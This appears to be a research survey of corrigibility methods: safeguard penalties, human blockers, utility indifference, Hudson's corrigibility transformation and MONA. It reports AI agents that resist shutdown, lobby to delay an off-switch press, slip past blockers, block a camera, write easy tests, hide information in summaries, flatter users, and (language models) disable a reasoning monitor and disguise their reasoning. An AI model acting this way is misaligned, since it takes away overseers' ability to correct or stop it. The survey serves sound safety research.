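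More recently, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, trained a simulated four-legged robot's policy to anticipate its safeguard. A robot that scuffs a foot may fall only several steps later, when correcting a single movement is too late. So they trained a network to predict whether the robot would stay up over a fixed number of future steps. The safeguard makes the smallest change to the robot's action that keeps this prediction from getting too much worse. An added training term, the anticipation loss, teaches the policy to need fewer such changes.

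The robot coped better with pushes, noise in its movements and unfamiliar ground than robots trained with PPO alone or with PPO and another learned safeguard, and its rewards were competitive. Predicting further ahead caught more of the delayed falls, but it also made training harder and could make the robot too cautious. Because the predictor, the safeguard and the anticipation loss were all new, these comparisons don't show how much the anticipation loss contributed.

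If a robot can change only its gait, anticipating the safeguard means walking more safely. But a robot that learned to anticipate a human overseer might also learn when she was unlikely to step in.

### When a person does the blocking

Engineers can't write a provable check for most of what overseers care about, so a person often has to decide what to block. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) was an early test of this approach, using programs learning to play three Atari games. For about four and a half hours, a person watched every frame and replaced any move that would have caused a catastrophe, and the program received a penalty for proposing the move. The researchers then trained a second program, the blocker, to imitate the person's decisions and take over.

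The researchers defined a catastrophe as moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, and as shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders. Programs trained with oversight learned both games well without causing any catastrophes, while those trained without it caused more than ten thousand in each game.

Saunders and colleagues also tested the penalty without the blocking. After the person had finished overseeing them, these programs could make catastrophic moves but lost many points for them. In Pong and Road Runner the penalty was greater than anything a program could earn in an episode, so a catastrophe always lost more points than the program could gain. The programs caused far fewer catastrophes than programs without oversight, but the rate never fell to zero.

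A penalty can't replace a block, even when the agent has nothing to gain from the forbidden action. The Pong program with a blocker had nothing to gain from catastrophic moves, but it kept proposing them at a rate of 0.012 per episode, or about once in 80 episodes. Once it stopped trying these moves, the penalty no longer appeared in its recent experience, and later training could make the moves likely again. Its chance of choosing one varied between one in a billion and 0.3. The attempts stopped completely only when the researchers turned learning off and made the program always choose its most likely move.

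Road Runner was harder. The catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, which a program could do to raise its score. Without oversight, programs lost 0.005 lives per frame. The first blocker worked well early on, but the program eventually learned to get past it, and the loss rate averaged 0.002 over training. After the researchers corrected mistakes in the blocker's training data and retrained it, the rate fell to 0.0001.

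The program tried actions at random, and training reinforced whatever got past the blocker and earned points, so the program could defeat the blocker without understanding it. A death that the blocker missed carried no penalty, so the penalty gave no protection when the blocker failed.

Penalties can make it harder for an overseer to collect examples of catastrophic moves. The blocker for Pong needed about 120 of them. The untrained program proposed one in every 166 observations, and the person spent 0.8 seconds on each observation, so collecting the examples took 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about four and a half hours. Once the program had learned to avoid these moves, it proposed one only about every 100,000 observations. Saunders and colleagues calculate that collecting the examples from a program like that would have taken 110 days.

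### Training for the day the overseer leaves

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021), Wagener, Boots and Cheng wanted agents that remain safe after training, when nobody is there to intervene. The self-driving car whose supervisor always takes over before it leaves the road also has to be safe without the supervisor.

One method for blocking unsafe actions needs a backup policy that is safe but may be bad at the task. Each time the agent proposes an action, the safeguard estimates how much more likely a disaster is than if the backup policy chose the action. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the backup policy takes over, but in the agent's training record the episode ends there with a reward of −1. The record leaves out whatever the backup policy does next, so the agent can't learn to rely on being rescued.

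Wagener and colleagues prove two guarantees for an agent that comes within ε of the best possible result in this altered task. With the safeguard gone, its chance of a disaster is at most ε higher than the backup policy's. Its return falls short of that of the best safe policy by at most

2P / (1 − γ) + ε

where *P* is the probability that the safeguard would have overridden the best safe policy. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so with γ = 0.99 no policy can have a return above 100. If P is 1%, the agent loses at most 2 plus ε. If P is 50%, the bound is 100 plus ε, which guarantees nothing. The method therefore works well only if the safeguard rarely objects to the best way of doing the task.

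Unlike a safely interruptible agent, Wagener's agent loses all the reward it would have earned after an intervention, plus a penalty of 1. It would therefore gain a great deal by disabling the safeguard, if it could. Whether that matters depends on whether an agent that turns off its safeguard is more dangerous than one that behaves badly once the safeguard is gone.

### Learning from a takeover

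*Res-HIL* slightly reduces the robot's reward for the moves that led up to a human takeover, and also trains the robot to choose actions more like the person's.

The penalty is small and applies to the last three moves before a takeover, which together take less than half a second. It subtracts 0.018 from the reward for the first of these moves, 0.03 for the second and 0.05 for the last. To keep the penalty from overwhelming the reward for success, only the first two takeovers in an episode count, so the robot can lose at most about 0.2, compared with the 10 it earns for completing the task.

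The researchers trained a robot arm on five tasks, such as inserting a peg and routing a cable, for 20 to 45 minutes each. Its starting policy, learned from 20 demonstrations, succeeded 28% to 70% of the time, depending on the task. After training, the arm succeeded 88% to 100% of the time.

On the easier of the two peg tasks, the researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time. The full version reached 100% in eight minutes. Without the penalty, the robot reached 92% after half an hour, and the person had to keep stepping in. Without copying the person's actions, it reached only 20%. So on this task the robot learned much more from copying the person than from losing reward before a takeover.

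This is encouraging for corrigibility because copying, like the push towards the safe action, changes what the robot does without giving it a reason to avoid supervision. The rest of the update should also give the robot little reason to avoid takeovers because, like Virtual Sarsa, it credits the executed action and bases its forecast on the robot choosing the next one. The penalty brings takeovers back into the estimates. Designers could drop it, but training would be slower.

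### Avoiding the action or avoiding the stop

An agent can avoid a penalty for blocked attempts by proposing something better or by making it less likely that anyone will stop it.

The problem is clearest in RLIF, the robot-training method that uses takeovers as its reward signal. The signal is useful when nobody can write down a reward for the task, but it makes avoiding takeovers the robot's only objective.

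Suppose a person takes over after 80% of a robot's clumsy grasps in the open but only 10% of those behind a shelf, where she can't see well. If each takeover carries a penalty of 1, the average penalty for a clumsy grasp is 0.8 in the open and 0.1 behind the shelf. A careful grasp incurs no penalty in either place, so a robot that learns to grasp carefully gains nothing by moving behind the shelf. But the robot may learn to move behind the shelf first. That removes seven eighths of the penalty for clumsy grasps, leaving little incentive to learn a better grasp.

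The drone experiments can't show which of the two lessons an agent would learn if both were available. The safeguard checked every action and nothing the drone did could weaken it, so the drone could reduce interventions only by proposing safer actions or by staying in situations where more of its proposals were safe. The results show that a penalty can teach an agent to satisfy a reliable check, but not how the agent would respond to an unreliable one.

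*Res-HIL* has a similar limit. The arm could not stop the operator from taking control, and its high success rates suggest that it reduced takeovers by getting better at the tasks. Wagener and colleagues' guarantee is stronger evidence that an agent can learn to avoid the bad action itself, because it covers behaviour after the safeguard is removed. The guarantee holds only if the safeguard reliably catches dangerous proposals during training, and a person behind a shelf does not catch them reliably.

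Road Runner is the exception among these experiments. The agent couldn't switch the blocker off, but it found situations in which the blocker failed. This doesn't show that the penalty caused the evasion, because dying earned points, which gave the agent a reason to get past the blocker even without a penalty. In Pong, where a catastrophe earned nothing, the blocker stopped every agent the researchers tried, including one they had trained to seek catastrophes.

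An experimenter could separate the two lessons by giving an agent a way to disable its safeguard and training copies that differ only in the size of the penalty. The inequality from the warehouse, p(V − v + k) > c, predicts that more copies will disable the safeguard as the penalty *k* rises, unless they find a safe action that gives as much reward. Balogh's simulations, in which the "child" could switch off the "mother", come close to this test, but a blocked child lost its turn and received no separate penalty. The experimenter should also include copies that learn by imitating the overseer's replacement action and receive no penalty. If imitation works as *Res-HIL* suggests, those copies should improve their proposals, and they should disable the safeguard no more often than copies that learn nothing from being blocked.

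## Rewarding the proposal itself, by prediction or by approval

If an overseer's corrections reduce a robot's ordinary reward, the robot gains by avoiding her, even if it learns by copying the actions she substitutes for its own. Designers can remove this loss of reward by scoring the action the robot proposed instead of what happened afterwards. A blocked proposal has no result to score, so its value has to be estimated. One estimate is a **counterfactual reward**, which is based on what the proposal would have achieved if nobody had corrected it. The other is the overseer's opinion of the proposal.

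### Compensating an agent for being switched off

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a hypothetical AI whose motives nobody fully understands, and a person ready to blow it up if it turns against people. This gives little protection, because a clever AI would start by taking control of the explosives or the person. If the AI counted being blown up as exactly as good as defecting successfully, it might still defect, but it would leave the explosives alone, since disarming them would only complicate its plan.

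To produce this indifference, Armstrong adjusts the AI's utility function, which gives every possible course of events a number that the AI tries to make large on average. The explosives go off if a random event, such as a quantum measurement, has the result 1. Take all the possible worlds with the same history up to the measurement. Let U₁ be their average utility if the result is 1, and U₀ their average utility if it is 0. The new utility v is the same as the old utility u when the result is 0. When the result is 1, it is

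v = u − U₁ + U₀

If carrying on is worth 100 to the AI on average and exploding is worth 0, the designers add 100 to its utility in every world with an explosion. Armstrong proves that the AI will then make the same decisions before the measurement, whatever the chance of an explosion. The designers don't need to understand what the AI wants, as long as they can adjust its utility function.

An AI can't influence a quantum measurement, but it might influence whether a person presses a button. Soares and colleagues therefore studied an agent that acts once, sees whether its programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and then acts again. It has an ordinary utility function, U_N, and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down. If a fixed reward for shutting down is too low, the agent will give something up to keep the button from being pressed, and if it is too high, the agent may do something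 alarming so that the programmers press it.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) shows how exact a fixed payment would have to be. In a simulation, an all-knowing agent runs a car factory. A petrol car earns it 2 until the public presses a button to end petrol production, and −2 afterwards. An electric car always earns 1. The agent can give up a tenth of its output to lobby for an earlier or later press. With these rewards, it lobbied for a later one. Raising the reward for electric cars after the press to exactly 2 stopped the lobbying. At 1.5 the agent still lobbied for delay, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier press.

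Soares and colleagues let the payment follow the agent's expectations instead. If someone presses the button, the agent receives U_S plus a compensating term that depends on its first action, a₁:

f(a₁) = E[U_N | button not pressed; a₁] − E[U_S | button pressed; a₁]

The first part of the compensating term f gives the agent the reward it would have expected if left running. The second part subtracts the reward it expects from shutting down. If the agent expects 10 from running and 1 from shutting down, f is 9, so it expects 10 whether or not the button is pressed. If it comes to expect 15 from running, f rises to 14. After the button is pressed, the agent can no longer change f, so it does best to shut down.

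### Gaming the compensation and neglecting the switch

The compensating term gives the agent a way to gain from bad luck. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent on heads and 0 on tails. An agent that just watches expects 5. But it could first build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the first part of f would be 10. The agent would get 10 after heads and expect 10 in compensation after tails. Soares and colleagues compare this with what David Lewis called "an irrational policy of managing the news".

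Armstrong's original version compares worlds with the same history, so it would compare tails with tails. That doesn't fully solve the problem, because once the arm is in place, the probability of tails without a press is zero, so the average utility of such worlds is zero divided by zero. Armstrong recommended a quantum measurement partly to avoid this error. Soares and colleagues suggest asking what would have happened if the coin had landed as it did but nobody had pressed the button, though they leave the details to future work.

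The compensation also depends on the agent's beliefs. Hudson points out that an agent could gain by convincing itself that it would have done extremely well if left alone.

Soares and colleagues found it harder to answer the other main objection, that an indifferent agent has no reason to keep its off-switch working. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. Adding a feature that stops the machines when someone presses the button takes some work, which lowers U_N from 100 to 99. If the agent leaves the feature out, the machines will keep running after a press, which lowers U_S by 1,000, but the second part of f adds the 1,000 back. The agent expects 100 without the feature and 99 with it, whether or not anyone presses the button, so it leaves the feature out.

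This follows from requiring the agent to behave exactly like an ordinary maximiser of U_N until someone presses the button, since such a maximiser would leave the feature out too. Designers would have to decide how much ordinary performance the agent should give up to protect the switch. They can't tell it to put the switch above everything else, because it might then spend all its resources checking that it could still shut down.

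Holtman's solution to this problem is a safety layer that calculates the balancing term when someone presses the button. Holtman proves that the resulting agent has an incentive to protect the layer and meets the five requirements set by Soares and colleagues: the agent should shut down when someone presses the button, not prevent a press, not cause one, build only agents that also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise pursue its ordinary goal. The proofs exclude hostile worlds, in which other forces are strong enough to break the safety features. Holtman also reports a later example of an agent that meets every requirement but is still less corrigible than its designers would want.

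Armstrong extended indifference to agents that learn their values from people. Such an agent may have an incentive to influence which values it will learn, and *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an indifferent agent without that incentive. *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) collects several versions of indifference and applies them to the example of a robot at a concert. The robot is supposed to give wristbands only to adults at the door, then sell drinks to people wearing them. Because it earns reward for sales, it gives everybody a wristband.

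The paper describes three ways to stop this:

- **Use an imaginary policy.** Sales count only if the customer would have had a wristband had the robot checked everyone's ID. What the robot really does at the door then makes no difference to which sales count.
- **Use random checks.** People check the ID of 1% of customers at random, and only sales to those customers count. The robot can't influence these checks.
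- **Correct the reward.** When the robot moves from the door to the bar, it receives a payment that cancels whatever it gained by giving out extra wristbands.

The first method needs a sensible policy to imagine, and it doesn't let people control the robot through what actually happens. The third has a weakness like that of the neglected off-switch. The paper concedes that the corrective reward is unstable, because an agent would expect neither to gain nor to lose by deleting it.

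### Moving an interrupted agent into a simulation

Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, wanted to avoid calculating compensation. They argue that it is hard to find the right amount and attach it to the right states. Switching off learning during an interruption doesn't help either, because an agent that can't earn reward for part of a trial still ends it with less.

Instead, their button moves the agent into a virtual copy of its surroundings. The agent then receives sensor data from the copy and sends its commands to a virtual body. Meanwhile, the real robot stops, and a person can steer it to safety. The agent keeps earning reward for its task in the simulation, so it never learns to associate the button with losing reward.

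For this to work, the simulation has to produce the same kind of data as the real sensors, and actions in it must have the same effects as real ones. The agent may learn to avoid the button if the task is harder in the simulation, or to get itself interrupted if the task is easier there.

Bringing the agent back causes another problem, because the person may have moved the robot far from its work. Riedl and Harrison handle this by copying the agent. One copy stays in the simulation and keeps learning, while the other steers the real robot back without learning. When the real robot reaches a state with the highest reward the agent has received, the simulation ends and the real robot receives what the virtual copy learned. If the switch came earlier, the agent's reward would drop, which might eventually teach it to disable the button.

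In their test world, an agent earns 10 points for each step it spends in one cell of a grid and loses 1 point for each step elsewhere. A simulated person walks around and sometimes presses a button, which sends the agent away from that cell. Over 1,000 steps, an uninterrupted agent earned 9,967 points. When the interruptions started only after training, the agent earned 5,655, so the simulation has to replace 4,312 points of lost reward.

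The simulation works as a counterfactual reward, predicted by running a copy of the world. Riedl and Harrison say that the agent must believe it is still at work, but whether this matters depends on what it has learned to want. An agent that wants only reward could know about the simulation and not mind, because it would be rewarded either way. But every interruption would set back an agent that wants boxes stacked in the real warehouse, and once it discovered the simulation, it would have a reason to disable the button. Utility indifference, by contrast, doesn't depend on keeping the agent ignorant.

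### Hudson's transformation, step by step

Hudson, who presented the final version of the corrigibility transformation at the ICML conference in 2026, rewards each action for how well it would have served the original goal if the agent had refused all updates. An update is any authorised change to the goal, including shutdown. The construction has four steps:

1. **Pay for the future at once.** The agent immediately receives the whole discounted return that its chosen action is predicted to bring, and its own discount factor becomes 0. This doesn't yet make it corrigible. Disabling an off-switch still raises the predicted return, so the agent still does it.
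2. **Let the agent refuse for free.** With every action, the agent also chooses whether to accept or refuse any update that arrives while it acts. An agent that can simply refuse has no reason to spend effort on preventing requests.
3. **Pay as if it had refused.** The agent receives the predicted return for taking the action and refusing updates, even if it accepts them. It is now indifferent between accepting and refusing.
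4. **Add a small bonus for accepting.** This breaks the tie.

The resulting reward for action *a* in state *s* is

R_C(s, a, i) = Q(s, a, refuse) + δ × i

where *i* is 1 if the agent accepts updates and 0 if it refuses, and δ (delta) is the bonus. Q is the predicted return under the original goal, on the assumption that the agent will go on pursuing that goal.

The off-switch grid from earlier sections makes a good example. The detour to the button scores 38. The direct path scores 42, or about −100 if the agent accepts a shutdown, which makes an average of (42 − 100)/2 = −29 for an agent that always accepts. With a bonus of 1, the values are:

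| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path, refuse | 42 | 42 |
| Direct path, accept | −29 | 43 |
| Detour to the button, refuse | 38 | 38 |
| Detour to the button, accept | 38 | 39 |

The choice that was worst under the original goal is now the best. The agent gets its bonus for being willing to accept an update, whether or not one arrives, so it has no reason to provoke requests.

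The agent receives the reward after it chooses an action but before it carries the action out. This timing is Hudson's answer to the worry about self-deception. If an action would change the agent's beliefs or goal, the change comes too late to affect the reward for that action.

### The theorem and its conditions

The first part of Hudson's main theorem is that the transformed goal is corrigible if the original goal is *basic*, meaning that it places no intrinsic value on which goal the agent has. Hudson tests for corrigibility by supposing that the goal would survive every authorised update. In the proof, this supposition doesn't change which actions are best, because the transformed reward already values each action as if the agent had refused every update.

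The second part is that the agent loses no performance before the first request for an update. It takes the same actions as an agent with the original goal, apart from accepting updates, so it earns the same expected return by the original measure. This also requires that an action has the same effects whatever the agent's goal, except that a goal may sometimes survive an update. This condition would fail if people treated an agent differently once they knew its goal. Hudson expects this would usually favour the corrigible agent, since people would be more willing to cooperate with it.

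The theorem assumes that someone can calculate Q. In practice, a neural network has to learn Q, and Hudson suggests using a second output of the network that chooses the actions. If no request arrives, refusing and accepting have the same result, so the network can learn from ordinary experience. To learn what happens when it refuses a real request, it sometimes has to refuse one, so Hudson suggests letting refusals take effect with a small probability.

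Errors in Q don't affect the choice between accepting and refusing, because both use the same estimate, but they can still lead the agent to choose the wrong action. The network might also learn to make false predictions about actions it isn't going to take, since nobody will find out they are false. Hudson proposes to prevent this by having two predictors compete.

### Two gridworlds and a coding test

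In Hudson's first experiment, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal worth 32 points. Two tiles on the way each produce a shutdown request 90% of the time, one authorised and one unauthorised. Each request has a button that disables it. The agent should disable the unauthorised request but accept the authorised one. Hudson trained 64 agents with each of five methods. The table shows how they responded to the authorised request when both tiles were active.

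| Training | Accepted shutdown | Refused shutdown | Pressed the button to prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 6% | 78% | 11% |
| Extra reward of 2 for shutting down | 6% | 78% | 11% |
| Extra reward of 128 for shutting down | 9% | 75% | 11% |
| No option to refuse | 0% | 0% | 63% |
| Corrigibility transformation | 89% | 0% | 3% |

The transformed agents accepted almost every request. They also reached the goal every time the authorised tile was inactive. Agents that couldn't refuse mostly learned to press the button, as the theory predicts.

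The row for the reward of 128 is harder to explain by incentives. These agents accepted a shutdown only 9% of the time, although accepting earned them four times as much as reaching the goal. All the agents had first practised on 512 episodes in which they refused every request, and these agents apparently never discovered how much they could earn by accepting. The transformation gives its bonus on every step, so an agent can discover it much sooner. The experiment therefore shows that the transformed reward is easy to learn, but it is weaker evidence of how a thoroughly trained agent would respond to the other rewards.

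In the second experiment, an agent earns 1 point for each fruit it picks. Some unripe fruits are supervised, and picking one triggers an update request 90% of the time. If the agent accepts, a policy that picks only ripe fruit replaces it. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent accepted an update, for grids with different amounts of fruit.

| Training | Fruit on 60% of tiles | 40% | 20% |
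|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 5.1% | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| Extra reward of 64 for updating | 96.4% | 88.0% | 74.4% |
| No option to refuse | 30.0% | 47.9% | 64.5% |
| Corrigibility transformation | 97.7% | 98.2% | 95.0% |

Agents that couldn't refuse avoided supervision. On the grids with the most fruit, they picked about 5 unsupervised unripe fruits per run but only 0.33 supervised ones.

Hudson writes that the transformed agents picked fruit without regard to supervision, but the figures give some reason to doubt this. On the same grids, these agents picked 1.09 supervised fruits per run and only 0.43 unsupervised unripe ones. The two kinds were equally common, so an agent that didn't care about supervision should have picked about the same number of each. These agents may have been seeking updates, which a corrigible agent shouldn't do. On the grids with the least fruit, the numbers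 were much closer, at 1.06 and 0.81.

The final version adds a test with language models. Hudson gave three models programming problems that they could solve only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would read their reasoning. Given the option to disable the monitor, Kimi-K2.5 did so on 87.5% of problems, GLM-5-Turbo on all of them and GPT-OSS-120B on 32.8%. Hudson then changed the stated goal to acting as if they would disable the monitor, without actually doing so. The rates fell to 3.1%, 0% and 0%. The share of cases in which Kimi-K2.5 tried to disguise its reasoning also fell, from 46.6% to 0.2%.

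This is weak evidence for the theory, partly because nobody trained the models on a transformed reward. The new prompt included an instruction not to disable the monitor, so the models may just have been following it. The prompt also left out the original aim of not getting caught, which had given them a reason to disguise their reasoning.

### What the transformation doesn't fix

Accepting updates doesn't make an agent's proposals better. If the original reward leaves out some danger, Q leaves it out too, and the agent keeps proposing dangerous actions until someone changes its goal. Hudson acknowledges that the agent may do permanent damage before then. People also have to know what change to ask for, which may be difficult if they no longer understand the agent's work or can't manage without the agent.

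Letting the agent refuse without penalty is itself a risk. The theory relies on this option to make other forms of resistance pointless, and the bonus should keep the agent from using it. But if training goes wrong and the agent ends up with its original goal, the designers will have given it a simple way to reject correction.

Hudson's basic transformation doesn't ensure that a corrigible agent will build corrigible successors either. An extended version lets an agent refuse updates on behalf of every agent it creates, and penalises the agent for creating any that aren't corrigible. To apply the penalty, designers must define what counts as creating an agent. The larger the penalty, the more the agent will sacrifice to exploit a loophole in that definition.

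Thornley's proposal keeps the reward unchanged but has the agent compare only histories of the same length. The agent therefore never weighs a long history without a shutdown against a short one that ends in a shutdown, so it has no reason to give anything up for a longer history. Hudson objects that this can reduce performance, and that the agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty.

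Holtman's safety layer is closer to Hudson's method, since it also cancels the effect of an update on the agent's prospects. Safe interruptibility works only if the description of the world leaves out the agent and its shutdown signals, and Hudson thinks Holtman's layer has a similar problem. This is puzzling, because Holtman's model explicitly includes the agent, its successors and the people around it as parts of the physical world. The clearer difference is that Hudson's agent can learn its predictions from experience, without a model of the world.

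### Whether a goal can welcome every correction

The researcher Alex Turner has argued that one form of corrigibility is incoherent. Suppose an agent will end up in state A, B or C, and its reward depends only on which one. At the start, the agent can disable correction and choose the state itself. If it doesn't, its overseer will choose the state.

If she is going to choose A, the agent strictly prefers to accept correction only if it values A more than the best of A, B and C, which is impossible because A is one of the three. The agent can at most be indifferent, and only if A is the best state or tied for best. To be indifferent whichever state she chooses, it must value all three equally, which leaves it with no goal to pursue.

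The reward could also depend on whether the agent was corrected. If every outcome with correction is rewarded more than every outcome without it, the agent will always accept correction. But if the overseer was going to leave it alone, the agent will manipulate her into correcting it.

The argument is sound for an agent with fixed preferences about how things end. It doesn't apply to Hudson's agent, which is rewarded for the choice it makes now, because the value of that choice depends on a prediction about the particular environment. The agent can be willing to accept correction without preferring the outcome that correction leads to. This is consistent with Turner's analysis, which suggests that rewards may avoid the problem if they depend on how the environment works.

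Hudson's method doesn't completely avoid this problem, though. The transformation doesn't strictly discourage resistance that has no downside for the agent, and disabling correction has none in Turner's example. The designers would have to make sure that resisting has some downside.

### Asking the overseer instead

A predicted reward contains every mistake in the original goal. The alternative is to ask a person whether the proposal is a good idea. Paul Christiano proposed *approval-directed* agents of this kind in 2014. In his example, an agent called Arthur estimates how highly a person called Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh thought about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur has no goal for the world that a correction could frustrate, and it doesn't hide the off-switch if Hugh would disapprove.

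Christiano argued in 2017 that an agent of this general kind would become corrigible because its overseer would want it to be. His argument depends on what the agent learns to want. An agent that wants something else could behave exactly as the overseer would like until it no longer needed the overseer's approval.

In 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought similarly argued that developers should supervise the process by which an AI system works, not only its outcomes. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues introduced in 2025, turned the idea into a training method. The agent is myopic because training credits each step only with the score for that step, but the overseer's approval takes into account how the step is likely to help later.

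MONA and Hudson's method both set the agent's discount factor to 0 and give it an estimate of its action's future value. The agent makes this estimate in Hudson's method, and the overseer makes it in MONA.

### Why a short horizon removes the gain

Suppose an agent earns a rating of 5 for each step of honest work. It could instead spend one step corrupting the overseer's records, which she would rate −10, and then earn 20 on every later step for worthless work. With a discount factor of 0.9, the return is 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 for honest work and −10 + 0.9 × 20/(1 − 0.9) = 170 for corrupting the records, so ordinary reinforcement learning favours corrupting them.

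Under MONA, the later ratings don't count towards the first step, so the agent compares 5 with −10 and works honestly. The overseer only has to rate the tampering below honest work when the agent proposes it. She doesn't need to realise that the tampering would make her later ratings worthless.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings. In one, a language model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program, and receives reward if the program passes. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were easy to pass. Under MONA, the tests received their own score, so making them easy did not increase the model's reward.

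In another setting, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary. The reward favoured decisions biased by nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the summary and use it in the loan decision. MONA removed the incentive to do this because a hidden message increases the reward only at the second step.

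The last setting most closely resembles an agent disabling its overseer. An agent in a grid earns reward for pushing boxes into a hole, but its designers want it to push in only one. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera's view with one box so that it could push in more, while the MONA agent pushed in only one.

None of these experiments required the overseer to recognise the whole scheme. But the schemes all had at least two steps, and the reward came after the step that made it possible. MONA doesn't help if an agent can do the damage and collect the reward in the same step. If a developer treats an hour of a language model's work as one step, the model has plenty of time to do both.

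### What approval costs

Hudson's first step shows what would cause a loss of performance. If the overseer rated every action at exactly its predicted return, the short-sighted agent would do as well as a far-sighted one, but it would also disable her whenever that raised the predicted return. Approval protects her only if she rates such actions below their predicted return, and the agent then gives up the reward they would have brought.

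The overseer may also undervalue harmless actions. Suppose a warehouse robot could take a minute to rearrange some shelves and save ten minutes later. An ordinary reinforcement learner might try this by chance and learn that it saves time. A MONA agent will learn it only if the overseer recognizes the benefit, because the time saved later doesn't count toward the agent's reward. The method therefore performs worst where reinforcement learning is most useful, in finding long plans that people haven't thought of. The overseer can reduce the loss by studying what earlier plans achieved, but if she rewards any step that led to good results, the agent again has a reason to plan ahead.

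Overrating proposals is more dangerous than underrating them. An agent that can choose among many proposals will tend to find the ones the overseer overrates. If a hundred proposals are all worth 5 and her ratings are off by up to 3 either way, the agent will probably choose one she rates near 8. It may also learn to make bad proposals look good. Hudson cites OpenAI's models, which became too flattering when they were trained to win users' approval. A short horizon doesn't prevent this, because flattery wins approval immediately.

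The agent might also interfere with the rating of its current step, for instance by changing the record before the overseer sees it. Designers can guard against this by having her rate the action before the agent takes it, as Hudson does with the predicted reward.

Suppose the overseer approves a harmful proposal and then sees her mistake. An agent with a long-term goal might try to stop her from changing the rating, because the change would reduce its reward on every similar step in the future. A MONA agent that has learned what its training rewards gains nothing in the current step by protecting its future ratings.

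## Counting attempts and completed acts by language-model agents

An overseer who rates an agent's proposals has to know when the agent has made one. A language model acts by writing text, some of which the surrounding software turns into action. For example, the model may decide, while reasoning in writing, to refund a customer. It then issues a **tool call**, a structured command that names a program to run and the inputs to give it. If nothing stops the call, the software runs it, but the customer may still not get the money.

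The tool call is the proposed action. The written plan is only evidence of the intention behind the call, because a model can drop a plan before making any call, or make a call that does not appear in its written reasoning.

Several steps separate a tool call from its effect. *LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that checks every call against a written policy. The guard reads the current records and decides whether to allow the call. If so, it logs the call as sent before running the tool, then logs a success, a failure or an unknown result. If the agent may issue a refund only once, the guard treats that refund as used as soon as it logs the call, even if no reply arrives, because the agent might otherwise try again and pay twice.

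A reported success doesn't guarantee the effect either. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to widen the channels in a cooling plate from 1.5 to 1.6 millimetres. The design program may save the file and report success while the channels are still 1.5 millimetres wide. An evaluator can therefore get four totals from the same run, depending on whether she counts plans, calls, calls that ran, or changes in the world.

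### Alignment as trying

In 2018 Paul Christiano proposed calling an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. This definition concerns the AI's motives, not its knowledge or skill. An assistant that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges can still be aligned, as long as it bought them because it thought she wanted apples. By this definition, the invoice program is aligned even when it picks the wrong address.

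The definition separates having the wrong motive from being bad at the job, and Christiano thought wrong motives were the more urgent problem. Critics replied that some of the worst failures might come from well-meaning systems. An AI could try to help people and still corrupt their values, for instance with moral arguments that are persuasive but wrong.

Christiano also conceded that it is unclear how to apply ideas like motive to an AI. He thought it was a mistake to say that an AI is trying to do whatever its training rewarded. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but most people are not trying to have as many as possible.

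*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) uses Daniel Dennett's intentional stance to respond to some philosophers' doubts that AI systems have intentions. On this view, if ascribing goals to a system best explains its behaviour, that is good evidence that it has them. Even if this is right, an evaluator still has to find out which goals a particular system has.

### Looking for an intention in behaviour

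Computer scientists have no agreed definition of intention. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that a well-known textbook calls the search for one "the road to hell". In an influential 1990 account, Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque defined intention as choice with commitment. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) explains that, on this account, an agent that intends something looks for a way to achieve it and tracks whether its attempts succeed, but need not intend the side effects it expects. Models in this tradition usually take the agent's intentions as given, so they are little help with a trained network whose intentions nobody knows.

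Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention by the agent's reasons for choosing. An agent intends to cause an outcome if some alternative would be just as good for it, provided the outcome were guaranteed under that alternative too. In symbols, if π is the agent's policy, π′ an alternative and U its utility, the condition is

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with the outcome fixed as π would have produced it]

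In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as a side effect. Suppose Bob values the money at 100 and starting the fire at −5, so burning the garage is worth 95 to him and doing nothing is worth 0. If the money were guaranteed, doing nothing would be worth 100, which is more than 95, so he intends to get the money. If the loss of the car were guaranteed, doing nothing would still be worth 0, so he doesn't intend to destroy it. Guaranteeing both would also make doing nothing better than burning the garage, so the definition counts only the smallest set of outcomes that does this.

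The definition also covers means to an end. A robot that resists shutdown in order to fetch coffee intends to resist, because it would not resist if it were sure to stay on. Investigators could therefore study an agent that has disabled its off-switch by removing the threat of shutdown and checking whether it still disables the switch.

A failed attempt can still count, because the definition depends on how the agent believes the world works. Ward and colleagues apply this to a deviant causal chain. Louis sets out to kill his uncle, but he is so nervous on the way that he loses control of his car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. They conclude that Louis didn't kill him intentionally, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. The same conclusion applies to the gunman whose missed shot startled the pigs, since he didn't believe that a miss would cause a death.

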